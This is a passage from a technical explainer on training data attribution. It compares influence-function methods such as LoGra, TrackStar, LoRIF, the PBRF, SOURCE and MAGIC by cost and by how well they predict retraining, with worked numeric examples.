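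The projections can be random, or they can keep the directions in which K-FAC finds the most curvature. Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a dataset of a billion tokens. LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the processor memory. It suits a team that will query the same model and dataset many times and has the disk space to store the index of gradients.

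*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a related method designed to search an entire pretraining corpus. The paper applies it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its 365 million training passages, which contain 160 billion tokens. TrackStar first divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, recorded during training, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate. It then projects the gradient to 65,536 dimensions and corrects for curvature.

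TrackStar's curvature correction mixes two matrices, one computed from training gradients and one from query gradients. The queries in the study followed templates, such as a college's name followed by "is located in the following country". Without the mixture, TrackStar often retrieved passages that resembled the template instead of passages about the college. Adding the query matrix reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common.

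Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to length 1. For a query gradient of (1, 0), training gradients of (30, 40) and (0.6, 0.8) give dot products of 30 and 0.6, but after scaling both give 0.6. This prevents passages with very large gradients from appearing in every query's list. However, the scores no longer estimate how much removing a passage would change the measurement, so TrackStar is better for finding passages related to a particular query than for predicting that change.

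### Storing the gradients in less space

Larger projections give more accurate scores, but the index grows with the projection's dimension, and the curvature matrix grows with its square. LoRIF shrinks both. It approximates each layer's projected gradient as a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For the 384 × 96 matrix above, it stores 480 numbers instead of 36,864. Adding more columns and rows improves the approximation, but for a given amount of storage, keeping one of each and using a larger projection worked better in the paper's experiments.

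For the curvature, LoRIF finds the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most. If $U$ has these directions as columns and $\sigma_k^2$ is the curvature along direction $k$, the approximate inverse is

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac1\lambda\left[I-U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2+\lambda}\right)U^\top\right].$$

This divides by $\sigma_k^2+\lambda$ along the chosen directions and by $\lambda$ along all others. With a factor of four on each side instead of eight, storing the full curvature matrix for the GPT2-small layer would take about 87 gigabytes, while 4,096 directions take about 2.4 gigabytes.

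In one test with 1,000 queries on GPT2-small, LoGra took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. Compressing the gradients reduced the total to 11 seconds, and approximating the curvature reduced it to 7. LoRIF is most useful when disk space or the wait for each answer is the main constraint. But its most accurate setting on GPT2-small was slower than LoGra because it kept 32 columns and rows for each layer.

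### Leaving out the curvature

The simplest score is the dot product $q^\top g_i$, which treats the curvature as equal in every direction. This score measures how much a small training step on example $i$ would change the query's loss. Some versions scale both gradients to length 1, so they measure only the angle between them.

Dropping the curvature saves little time. *LoRIF* reports that on GPT2-small, with a stored index of the same size, plain dot products took 210 seconds and LoGra took 211. The times are close because both methods load the same gradients. Inverting LoGra's curvature matrices added only a one-time 13 minutes, and LoGra predicted the results of retraining far better than the dot products did. Plain gradient similarity is therefore mainly useful as a baseline, or as a quick first look before fitting the curvature.

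Comparing the network's internal activations for the two examples, instead of their gradients, takes even less compute. On GPT2-small this took 0.15 seconds for 487 queries, but it finds examples that the network represents similarly, which may not be the ones that changed its behaviour.

### Sampling nearby networks

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids inverting the Hessian. The method randomly varies the trained parameters and records how the losses on different examples rise and fall together. If changes that raise the loss on a training example also tend to raise the loss on the query, the example probably helps with the query.

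They sample parameters $\theta$ near the trained values $\hat\theta$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j\ell_j(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

Settings with a low training loss are more likely, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to the original network. Giving an example more weight makes settings with a high loss on it less likely. The derivative of the average measurement with respect to that weight is exactly $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, m)$, the negative covariance of the example's loss and the measurement. Removing the example reduces its weight by 1, so the estimated change in the average measurement is $+\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, m)$.

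Suppose four samples give losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a training example and 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 on a query. The sample covariance is about 0.023, which is the estimated increase in the query's loss from removing the training example.

The method agrees with the influence function when the loss is close to quadratic. The sampled parameters then follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$. If the example's loss and the measurement are roughly linear over the sampled range, their covariance is $q^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_i$, so $\gamma$ acts as damping. When the loss is not quadratic, the samples also reflect parts of its shape that a single matrix cannot describe.

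To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues repeatedly take a small training step, pull the parameters slightly back towards $\hat\theta$, and add random noise. At each sample, they compute the losses on all the training examples and queries. The method works for any differentiable network, and scoring every pair of tokens requires no extra training. But the scores depend on the step size, $\gamma$ and a setting that controls how strongly the samples favour a low loss, and there is no established rule for choosing them. The method was less accurate than EK-FAC on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling well.

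EK-FAC was around five times faster than sampling on image networks with about 2 million parameters, but sampling was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models tested, because it has no curvature matrices to fit. The language-model test covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, with 2,000 samples. Scoring all 232,585 training sequences of GPT2-small with that many samples would take 2,000 passes through the dataset, whereas a gradient index takes one. Sampling therefore suits a large model with a short list of candidate examples, or scoring individual tokens, but not searching a corpus.

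### What the computation costs

*LoRIF* reports resource use for GPT2-small and two openly published language models, OLMo-3-7B (7 billion parameters) and Apertus-70B (70 billion). The timings are for one H200, a high-end AI processor, except those for Apertus-70B, which are for two. A batch contains 487 queries for GPT2-small and 1,000 for the other models. The small and large indexes differ in how many numbers they store for each training example.

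| Model and training examples | Method | Preprocessing | Storage | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 233,000 | EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| | LoGra, small index | 16 minutes | 36 GiB | 16 seconds |
| | LoGra, large index | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| | LoRIF, small index | 18 minutes | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds |
| | LoRIF, large index | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
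| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoGra | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes |
| | LoRIF, small index | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 seconds |
| | LoRIF, large index | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 8 minutes |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoGra | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 18 minutes |
| | LoRIF, small index | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 4 minutes |
| | LoRIF, large index | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 14 minutes |

EK-FAC stores only its curvature matrices, so it must recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries. Someone with a single batch might still accept the 27 hours, because EK-FAC gave the most accurate scores on GPT2-small. Ten batches would take over eight days, compared with little more than an hour for LoGra's large index.

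For the two larger models, preprocessing takes about as long with LoRIF as with LoGra, because both spend almost all of that time computing each training gradient once. On OLMo-3-7B, this step took 67.5 of LoGra's 68 hours. LoRIF's large index took four hours longer to build than LoGra's but saved about five minutes per batch, so it would make up the extra time after 46 batches. It also used less than half the storage and gave better scores.

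The examples for the two larger models come from fine-tuning datasets, which are much smaller than a pretraining corpus. The OLMo-3-7B examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, so the 68 hours covered at most 2.3 billion tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take at least 30,000 hours on one processor, or about three and a half years. If the text were cut into 1,024-token examples, the index would take up about 40 terabytes with LoRIF's small setting and nearly 800 terabytes with LoGra.

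## How well estimates from the final weights predict retraining

Influence scores computed from a network's final weights have matched retraining results in some small networks but differed greatly from them in many larger ones. Researchers have disagreed about whether the scores or the retraining tests cause the mismatch, and about whether the scores estimate the effect of retraining at all.

### The dispute over accuracy

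Koh and Liang tested an image network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST digits. Their assumptions did not hold, because the network's loss was not convex and was still falling after 500,000 training steps. For each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, they removed that training image and trained for another 30,000 steps from the final weights. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

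Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They began with the Iris dataset, measurements of 150 flowers, because networks for it are small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. They attribute the lower correlations partly to curvature, which increased with depth and makes extrapolation along a straight line less accurate.

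For each of several larger image networks, they then chose the test image with the highest loss, removed the 40 highest-scoring training images one at a time, and continued training from the final weights. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, with the networks in rough order of depth.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
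|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

When training included weight decay, the estimates were worse for deeper networks on both datasets. Weight decay improved the estimates for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for three of the five networks were better without it. Each correlation comes from a single test image and can change a lot with the image. ResNet50's correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.36 to 0.09 when the test image was one with a typical loss.

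The accuracy of the estimates also depends on which training images are tested. On the small convolutional network, the estimates were good for the 100 highest-scoring training images and much worse for images at the 30th percentile of the scores. Koh and Liang had tested only the 100 most influential images, where the estimates are most likely to be accurate.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the retraining results were unreliable. Two more passes through the full dataset, with no image removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Changes that large can easily exceed the effect of removing one image.

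Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They note that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. But Epifano and colleagues computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer, so their result is weak evidence about how depth matters when the whole network is retrained. They also found that estimates were poor for the larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

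Their main objection is that the test continues training from the final weights, which is a fair substitute for retraining only if the network stays near the minimum it has already reached. In their experiment, the test loss of an MNIST network jumped sharply during this extra training, which suggests that the network had left that minimum. Basu and colleagues had defended the shortcut because, in their own comparison, it gave parameters close to those from retraining from scratch.

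Epifano and colleagues also show that a rank correlation can be misleading. Their Iris and MNIST networks both had a rank correlation of 0.85, but the predicted and actual changes lay along a line for the Iris network, while many points were far from the line for the MNIST network. Reports of a rank correlation should therefore include a plot of predicted against actual changes.

### Five sources of disagreement

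Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke down the difference between an influence score and the result of full retraining into five parts. They started with full retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched the influence calculation, measuring how much the result changed at each step.

The first change is to start from the final weights instead of the initial ones. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. One training example has the target $a = 1$ and the other $b = 1$, so training takes both parameters to 1. If we remove the second example and retrain from the start, $b$ stays at 0. If we continue from the trained values, $b$ stays at 1, because the remaining example doesn't affect it. Bae and colleagues call this difference the warm-start gap. It is zero when the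 loss has only one minimum.

The second change, damping, has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current weights, and produces the proximity gap. The third change addresses training that stopped early, since continuing it would change the weights even if no example were removed. Bae and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with one that the current weights already minimise, and call the resulting difference the non-convergence gap.

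The last two changes are approximations. Treating the network's nonlinear response as linear causes linearization error, and computing the corrected gradient approximately causes solver error.

The list 2, 4, 4, 5, 15 can illustrate all five. The fitted value starts at 0, and training stops when it reaches 5, short of the mean of 6. The table shows the new value after removing the 15, with a damping constant of 2. The last row uses two steps of LiSSA, the stochastic solver, with the loss divided by 20.

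| Calculation | New value | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from 0 until the loss is lowest | 3.75 | |
| Start from 5 instead | 3.75 | 0 |
| Add damping | 4.00 | +0.25 |
| Use a loss that is already lowest at 5 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Replace the response with a straight line | 3.33 | +0.33 |
| Stop the solver after two steps | 3.44 | +0.11 |

Unfinished training causes the largest gap here. With all five numbers in place, further training would have raised the value from 5 to 6, so the change from retraining without the 15 includes both this rise and the effect of the removal. The gaps partly cancel, so the final estimate is only 0.31 from the retrained value, even though one step alone moved it by 1.

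Bae and colleagues measured the gaps by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and comparing the networks' outputs on the training data. For logistic regression, all five gaps were small. For neural networks, the linearization and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller than the other three gaps. The networks ranged from small ones that predicted the strength of concrete to a two-layer language model. In the language model, unfinished training caused the largest gap.

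They also varied the settings of a small digit classifier. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five sources of error. A wider network had a smaller linearization error, and depth had no strong effect, which again differs from what Basu and colleagues found. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error.

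### The question the damped estimate answers

Stopping after the first three changes gives what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In the example its value is 3.00. For removing example $i$ from a network with trained weights $\hat\theta$, it is

$$\tilde\theta_{-i} = \arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_j D_j(\theta,\hat\theta)-\ell_i(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big].$$

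$D_j$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's output on example $j$ has moved. If $L_j$ is the loss as a function of the output, $\hat y_j$ the old output and $y_j$ the new one,

$$D_j = L_j(y_j)-L_j(\hat y_j)-\nabla L_j(\hat y_j)^\top(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

For each training example, the first term of the PBRF is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old output. For squared error, this is the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The first term therefore keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to what they were, the middle term raises the loss on example $i$, and the last term keeps the weights close to their old values. In the five-number list, the expression to minimise is $5(\theta-5)^2-(\theta-15)^2+(\theta-5)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=3$.

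The damped Gauss–Newton formula is the linear approximation to this response. Bae and colleagues tested it on networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence scores and three kinds of measured change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Trained further from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
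| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, even unrelated rankings typically have a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, so the differences within the first column mean little. Still, the scores showed no sign of predicting full retraining. The test was also harder than the one Basu and colleagues used, because it removed random examples instead of the highest-scoring ones.

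### Whether a different question rescues the method

Bae and colleagues argue that most users don't need the exact leave-one-out effect. Someone looking for mislabelled examples needs to know which ones pull the network away from what the rest of the data supports, and the PBRF can show that. They also regard the effect of extra training, which retraining includes, as a nuisance that the PBRF removes. Because the PBRF is well defined and computable, developers can also use it to check whether a new solver is more accurate. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* uses it as the reference for judging estimates of group effects.

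In the two-parameter model, the second example's influence score fails to predict the effect of retraining without it. The model fits that example exactly, so its gradient and influence score are both zero. The PBRF also predicts no change, because the damping holds $b$ at 1, so the score correctly describes how the finished model responds to removing the example. But a model retrained from the start without the example never learns it, and half the squared error on it rises from 0 to 0.5.

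Another objection is that the analyst chooses the damping value. Increasing it makes the scores agree better with the PBRF but moves the PBRF further from retraining, so scores that match the PBRF more closely can be less useful for predicting the effect of removing a data point.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argue that the scores predict only the effect of a limited number of further training steps. They prove that the formula doesn't need a convex loss. If training has stopped where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, slightly changing an example's weight creates a new zero-gradient point nearby. The formula approximates that point, but retraining isn't guaranteed to end there. They also show that even with every random choice fixed, two runs on slightly different losses can drift apart,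 so the predictions become less accurate as training continues.

The PBRF therefore justifies using influence functions to find examples to which a finished network is sensitive, but not to estimate the leave-one-out effect. A contributor who asks whether the model would have learned something without their text needs a comparison with retraining, because a close match with the PBRF is no evidence about that question.

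A score can match retraining poorly even if it was computed accurately. Li and colleagues studied a logistic regression with a single minimum, where they could compute the effects accurately. The ranking of training pictures by the effect of removing them still differed from the ranking by the effect of giving them extra weight. They recommend comparing an estimate with a reference that measures the same effect before calling it inaccurate.

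More recent work on language models is similarly divided. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the original form performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a version with more realistic assumptions.

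### A test with 2,550 training runs

*LoRIF* tests influence scores against its 2,550 runs of GPT2-small, which cover 50 seeds and 50 single removals from a set of 1,024 training sequences. Each sequence has 512 tokens and comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The 50 sequences to remove were chosen at random before any scores were computed. Runs with the same seed used the same starting weights and the same batches, except that a removed sequence's place in its batch was left empty.

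They measured the change in loss on 487 other passages and averaged it over the seeds. They computed the influence scores on all 50 full models and averaged those too. For each passage, they ranked the 50 removals by score and by measured effect, then compared the two rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.36 for LoGra, which stores projected gradients, and 0.40 for LoRIF, which compresses them further.

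These correlations are clearly above zero but well below one. If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means the scores put about 64% of pairs of sequences in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall probably comes from retraining noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds, so the scores may agree better with the true average effects.

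The 95% interval for LoRIF's correlation is 0.385 to 0.408, but it reflects only the variation from the choice of test passages. A different set of 50 removed sequences might have given a correlation outside that interval.

The corpus was also tiny, with about 524,000 tokens for a model with 124 million parameters. Each sequence made up a thousandth of the data. In the full WikiText-103 training set, a sequence's share would be less than 1/200 as large, so its effect would be harder to measure. The experiment can't show whether the correlation would be higher or lower on the full set.

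Averaging over seeds leaves out the effect on any particular model. Scores and effects vary more for a single seed than on average, so the correlation for one model may be much lower than a correlation of 0.40 between averages. Averages also leave out any effect on how much results vary between seeds.

### Removing the top and bottom of the ranking

A second experiment in *LoRIF* used all 232,585 training sequences. For each of ten test passages, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sequences and retrained the model with three seeds, then did the same for the lowest-scoring ones. With two methods and four removal sizes, this took 480 runs, not counting those on the full data. The table shows the average change in perplexity on the passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a rise means worse predictions.

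| Sequences removed | Top, LoRIF | Top, LoGra | Bottom, LoRIF | Bottom, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

With both methods, removing sequences estimated to help made predictions worse, and removing sequences estimated to hurt made them better. The top-ranked sequences had the largest effect per sequence. Removing 25% of the corpus took out 454 times as many sequences as removing 128 sequences did, but the increase in perplexity was only 15 times as large.

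Each run made three passes through the remaining data, so removing a quarter of the data also removed a quarter of the training steps. Part of the rise in perplexity may come from this shorter training. Comparing top and bottom removals of the same size avoids the problem because both have the same number of steps. At 25%, they differ by about 17 points for either method, so the ranking matters.

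The two methods performed almost equally. LoRIF's advantage was statistically clear only at 25% for top removals and at 1% and above for bottom removals. With only ten passages, small differences are hard to detect.

These results are compatible with a correlation of only 0.40 for single removals. The single sequences were a random sample, so most were probably in the middle of the ranking, whereas the group removals used its two ends. Errors in individual scores also partly cancel in a large group. The group experiment supports using scores to select data in bulk, but it doesn't show that the score of any one sequence is accurate or test whether the scores predict the size of a change.

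### Signs of an untrustworthy estimate

Several warning signs can be checked without retraining from scratch.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The top of the list changes with the damping | The proximity term dominates | Score with a tenth and ten times the damping, and compare the lists |
| Repeating the solver gives a different list | Solver error | Multiply the corrected gradient by $G+\lambda I$, which should give back the query's gradient |
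| The query's loss is still changing | Unfinished training | Train further on all the data, and compare the change with the predicted effects |
| A predicted change is as large as the loss itself | Linearization error | Compute the PBRF directly for a few examples |
| Another seed gives a different list | The scores are specific to one network | Score several networks, and average if the question is about a typical one |

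For the solver check, suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and the damped curvatures are 100 and 1. The corrected gradient should be (0.01, 1). If the solver returns (0.01, 0.6), multiplying this by the curvatures gives (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 1). The solver has converged in the steep direction but needs more steps to converge in the flat one.

An estimate can pass all these checks and still fail to predict retraining, because they mostly test how well it approximates the PBRF. Retraining is also needed if near-duplicates fill the top of the list. They may have a large joint effect that their individual scores don't show, so the whole cluster should be removed together. It is needed too if the only evidence for a method comes from its highest-scoring examples. That test should also include randomly chosen examples, use matched seeds, and plot predicted against actual changes.

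When a model is too large to retrain, researchers can test the estimates on a smaller one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used 270 retrained models to validate its scores on a network with 67 million parameters. It cites a finding by Khaddaj and colleagues that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways, which gives some reason to expect the method to work at a larger scale. But it warns that the validation doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

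## Following a data point through the training run

The influence function uses only a network's final weights, so it ignores when training used an example and how long training continued afterwards. Unrolled differentiation accounts for both by following the example's effect through the training run. The example makes a small change to the weights at the step that uses it, and each later step usually alters the size and direction of that change. The change that remains at the end of the run is an estimate of the example's effect on the finished network, whether or not training reached a minimum.

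### Three steps with one parameter

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain method that moves the parameters against each batch's gradient. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but the second leaves out the gradient of example $i$. They call the difference between the two sets of parameters SGD-influence.

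Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters before step $t$ of the original run, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $B$ the number of examples in a batch. Write $\Delta_t$ for the parameters without example $i$ minus the parameters with it. A step that uses the example moves the parameters by $-(\eta_t/B)\,g_i$ on its account, so leaving it out adds $(\eta_t/B)\,g_i$ to the difference. The rest of the batch pushes the two runs slightly differently because they are at different points. Their gradients differ by about $H_t\Delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. Together these give

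$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,g_i(\theta_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains example $i$ and 0 if it does not.

Suppose we fit one number $\theta$ to the values 15, 4 and 5 by gradient descent on squared error, taking one step per value in that order, with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss has a curvature of 2, so each step multiplies the nudge from any earlier value by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

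| Step | Value used | Slope | $\theta$ after the step | Same, without the 15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −30 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| 3 | 5 | −3.6 | 3.56 | 1.64 | −1.92 |

If training had used the 15 last, removing it would have lowered the final value by 2.67 instead of 1.92, because no later steps would have reduced its effect.

The recursion is exact here because the curvature is constant and training uses the 15 only once. For most losses the curvature changes as the parameters move. With the loss $\theta^4/4$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes $\theta$ from 1 to 0.9. If a removal had already lowered $\theta$ to 0.5, one step would take it to 0.4875. The difference between the two runs is then −0.4125, while the recursion predicts 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Such errors can add up over thousands of steps.

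### Scoring every example in one backward pass

Running the recursion forwards requires a separate nudge for every training example. Hara and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from one measurement. They start with $u$, the gradient of the measurement at the final parameters. At each step, from last to first, they score every example in the batch by the dot product of $u$ and $(\eta_t/B)\,g_i$, then replace $u$ with $u-\eta_t H_t u$. If training used an example several times, they add up its scores.

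In the three-step run, with $\theta$ as the measurement, $u$ is 1 at the last step, 0.8 at the second and 0.64 at the first. The scores for 5, 4 and 15 are therefore −0.36, −0.16 and −1.92, which exactly match the effects of removing each value.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every step. For GPT2-small, they take up about half a gigabyte per step, so storing 10,000 steps would take about 5 terabytes. In 2024, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reported that the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on had 300,000 parameters.

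Hara and colleagues checked their scores by retraining without each training example in turn, using sets of 200 examples drawn from census records, newsgroup posts or handwritten digits. They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the scores and the retraining results. Tau is 1 if every pair of examples is in the right order and 0 if only half the pairs are. For logistic regression, the average tau for their scores was between 0.93 and 0.95 on the three datasets, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for Koh and Liang's influence function. For a network with two layers of eight units, the averages were 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. A tau of 0.45 means that about 72% of pairs are in the right order.

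Their theory is less reassuring about long runs. For non-convex losses, the bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when longer runs use a smaller learning rate.

### TracIn and SOURCE

TracIn, a method from 2020, is cheaper because it ignores what later steps do to the nudge. It uses a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, and adds up the immediate effect of a step on the example at each one:

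$$s_i = \sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla m(\theta_k)^\top g_i(\theta_k).$$

Applying this idea to every step of the three-step run gives scores of −3, −0.2 and −0.36 for 15, 4 and 5. They add up to −3.56, the change in $\theta$ over the whole run with the sign reversed. TracIn therefore divides the change that happened during training among the data points. It overstates the effect of removing the 15, because without it the steps on 4 and 5 would have increased $\theta$ more.

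SOURCE, the method that *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces, keeps the later steps but summarises them. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Consider a direction with curvature $c$ in a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. A nudge from an earlier segment shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\eta Kc}$. An example that appears at random in the segment's batches contributes a new nudge of

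$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kc}}{c}\cdot\frac{g_i}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The table shows both factors for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, so that $\eta K$ is 10.

| Curvature $c$ | Share of an old nudge that survives | $(1-e^{-\eta Kc})/c$ | $1/(c+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 9.52 | 9.09 |

The last two columns are similar, and the last is what the damped influence function uses when the damping is $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1. An influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and a smaller damping constant corresponds to longer training.

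Segments are particularly useful when training has stages. If a company trains a model on web text and then on customer conversations, SOURCE can compute a web page's nudge in the first stage and shrink it according to the curvature of the second. The influence function instead treats the final weights as the best fit to both datasets at once. In experiments on models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did. It used six checkpoints, so it took about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same curvature approximation.

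### The influence function as a long-training limit

Suppose training on the list 2, 4, 4, 5, 15 has settled at the mean of 6 and continues with a learning rate of 0.1, using the average loss over all five numbers at each step. The slope of the loss for the 15 is −18, which contributes −3.6 to the average, so giving the 15 slightly less weight adds a nudge of −0.36 per unit of weight removed at each step. Each step also multiplies the existing nudge by 0.8. The total goes from −0.36 to −0.648 to −0.878 and approaches −1.8, where the fifth removed at each step balances the −0.36 added. The influence function gives the same −1.8 for removing the 15.

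Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this result without requiring a convex loss. The learning rate must fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the parameters can still move any distance. Training must also settle quickly enough at a local minimum where the example's gradient has no component along flat directions. If it ends at a saddle point instead, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, they expect the nudge to grow without limit.

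Even at a minimum, the two methods' predictions can differ along directions in which the loss is flat. Training doesn't undo a small parameter change in such a direction, so the final change depends on the history of the run, which the influence function leaves out. This made little difference for a small network that predicted concrete strength, because the measurements hardly changed along flat directions. The correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates.

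The theorem gives a reason to use the influence function for a network after long training, but it compares two derivatives with each other and doesn't compare either with the result of retraining. In the earlier model with parameters $a$ and $b$, a single example moves $b$ from 0 toward 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, $b$ reaches 0.999 after ten steps. By then the derivative of $b$ with respect to the example's weight is only 0.01, although removing the example would leave $b$ at 0. Here, longer training makes even the exact derivative a worse guide to the effect of removing the example.

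### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for single-model attribution, computes the derivative of a measurement with respect to each example's weight, with every random choice fixed. It uses a backward pass like Hara and colleagues', but tracks everything the optimizer carries from step to step, including any running averages of past gradients, so it works with optimizers other than plain SGD.

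An algorithm called REPLAY saves memory by recomputing most intermediate states when the backward pass needs them. For $T$ training steps, it stores about $\log T$ states and performs about $T\log T$ extra steps. In practice, one backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained ResNet-9, MAGIC's predicted losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. The correlation was 0.97 when they removed 1% of the instructions used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Predictions from two other methods, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions, had a correlation of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and were no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. Their predictions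 were also the wrong order of magnitude, while MAGIC's were close to the actual losses.

The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because TRAK averages over several networks and so cannot predict effects specific to one run. Still, MAGIC's correlation of 0.96 leaves little room for improvement. The correlation fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear estimate.

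These results do not show how accurate the score of a single image is. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so each prediction is the sum of 500 scores, and a few images with large effects can dominate the sum. There is some reason to trust the derivative for single images, because derivatives are usually more accurate for small changes. But if the network can learn something from only one image, that image could have a small derivative and a large effect, like the example that determined $b$, and a test on random subsets could easily miss it.

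MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that after a few hundred steps of ordinary training, the rest of the run was often smooth. Scores computed from that point exclude the effect of the data used in the earlier steps.

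### Sharing replays between queries

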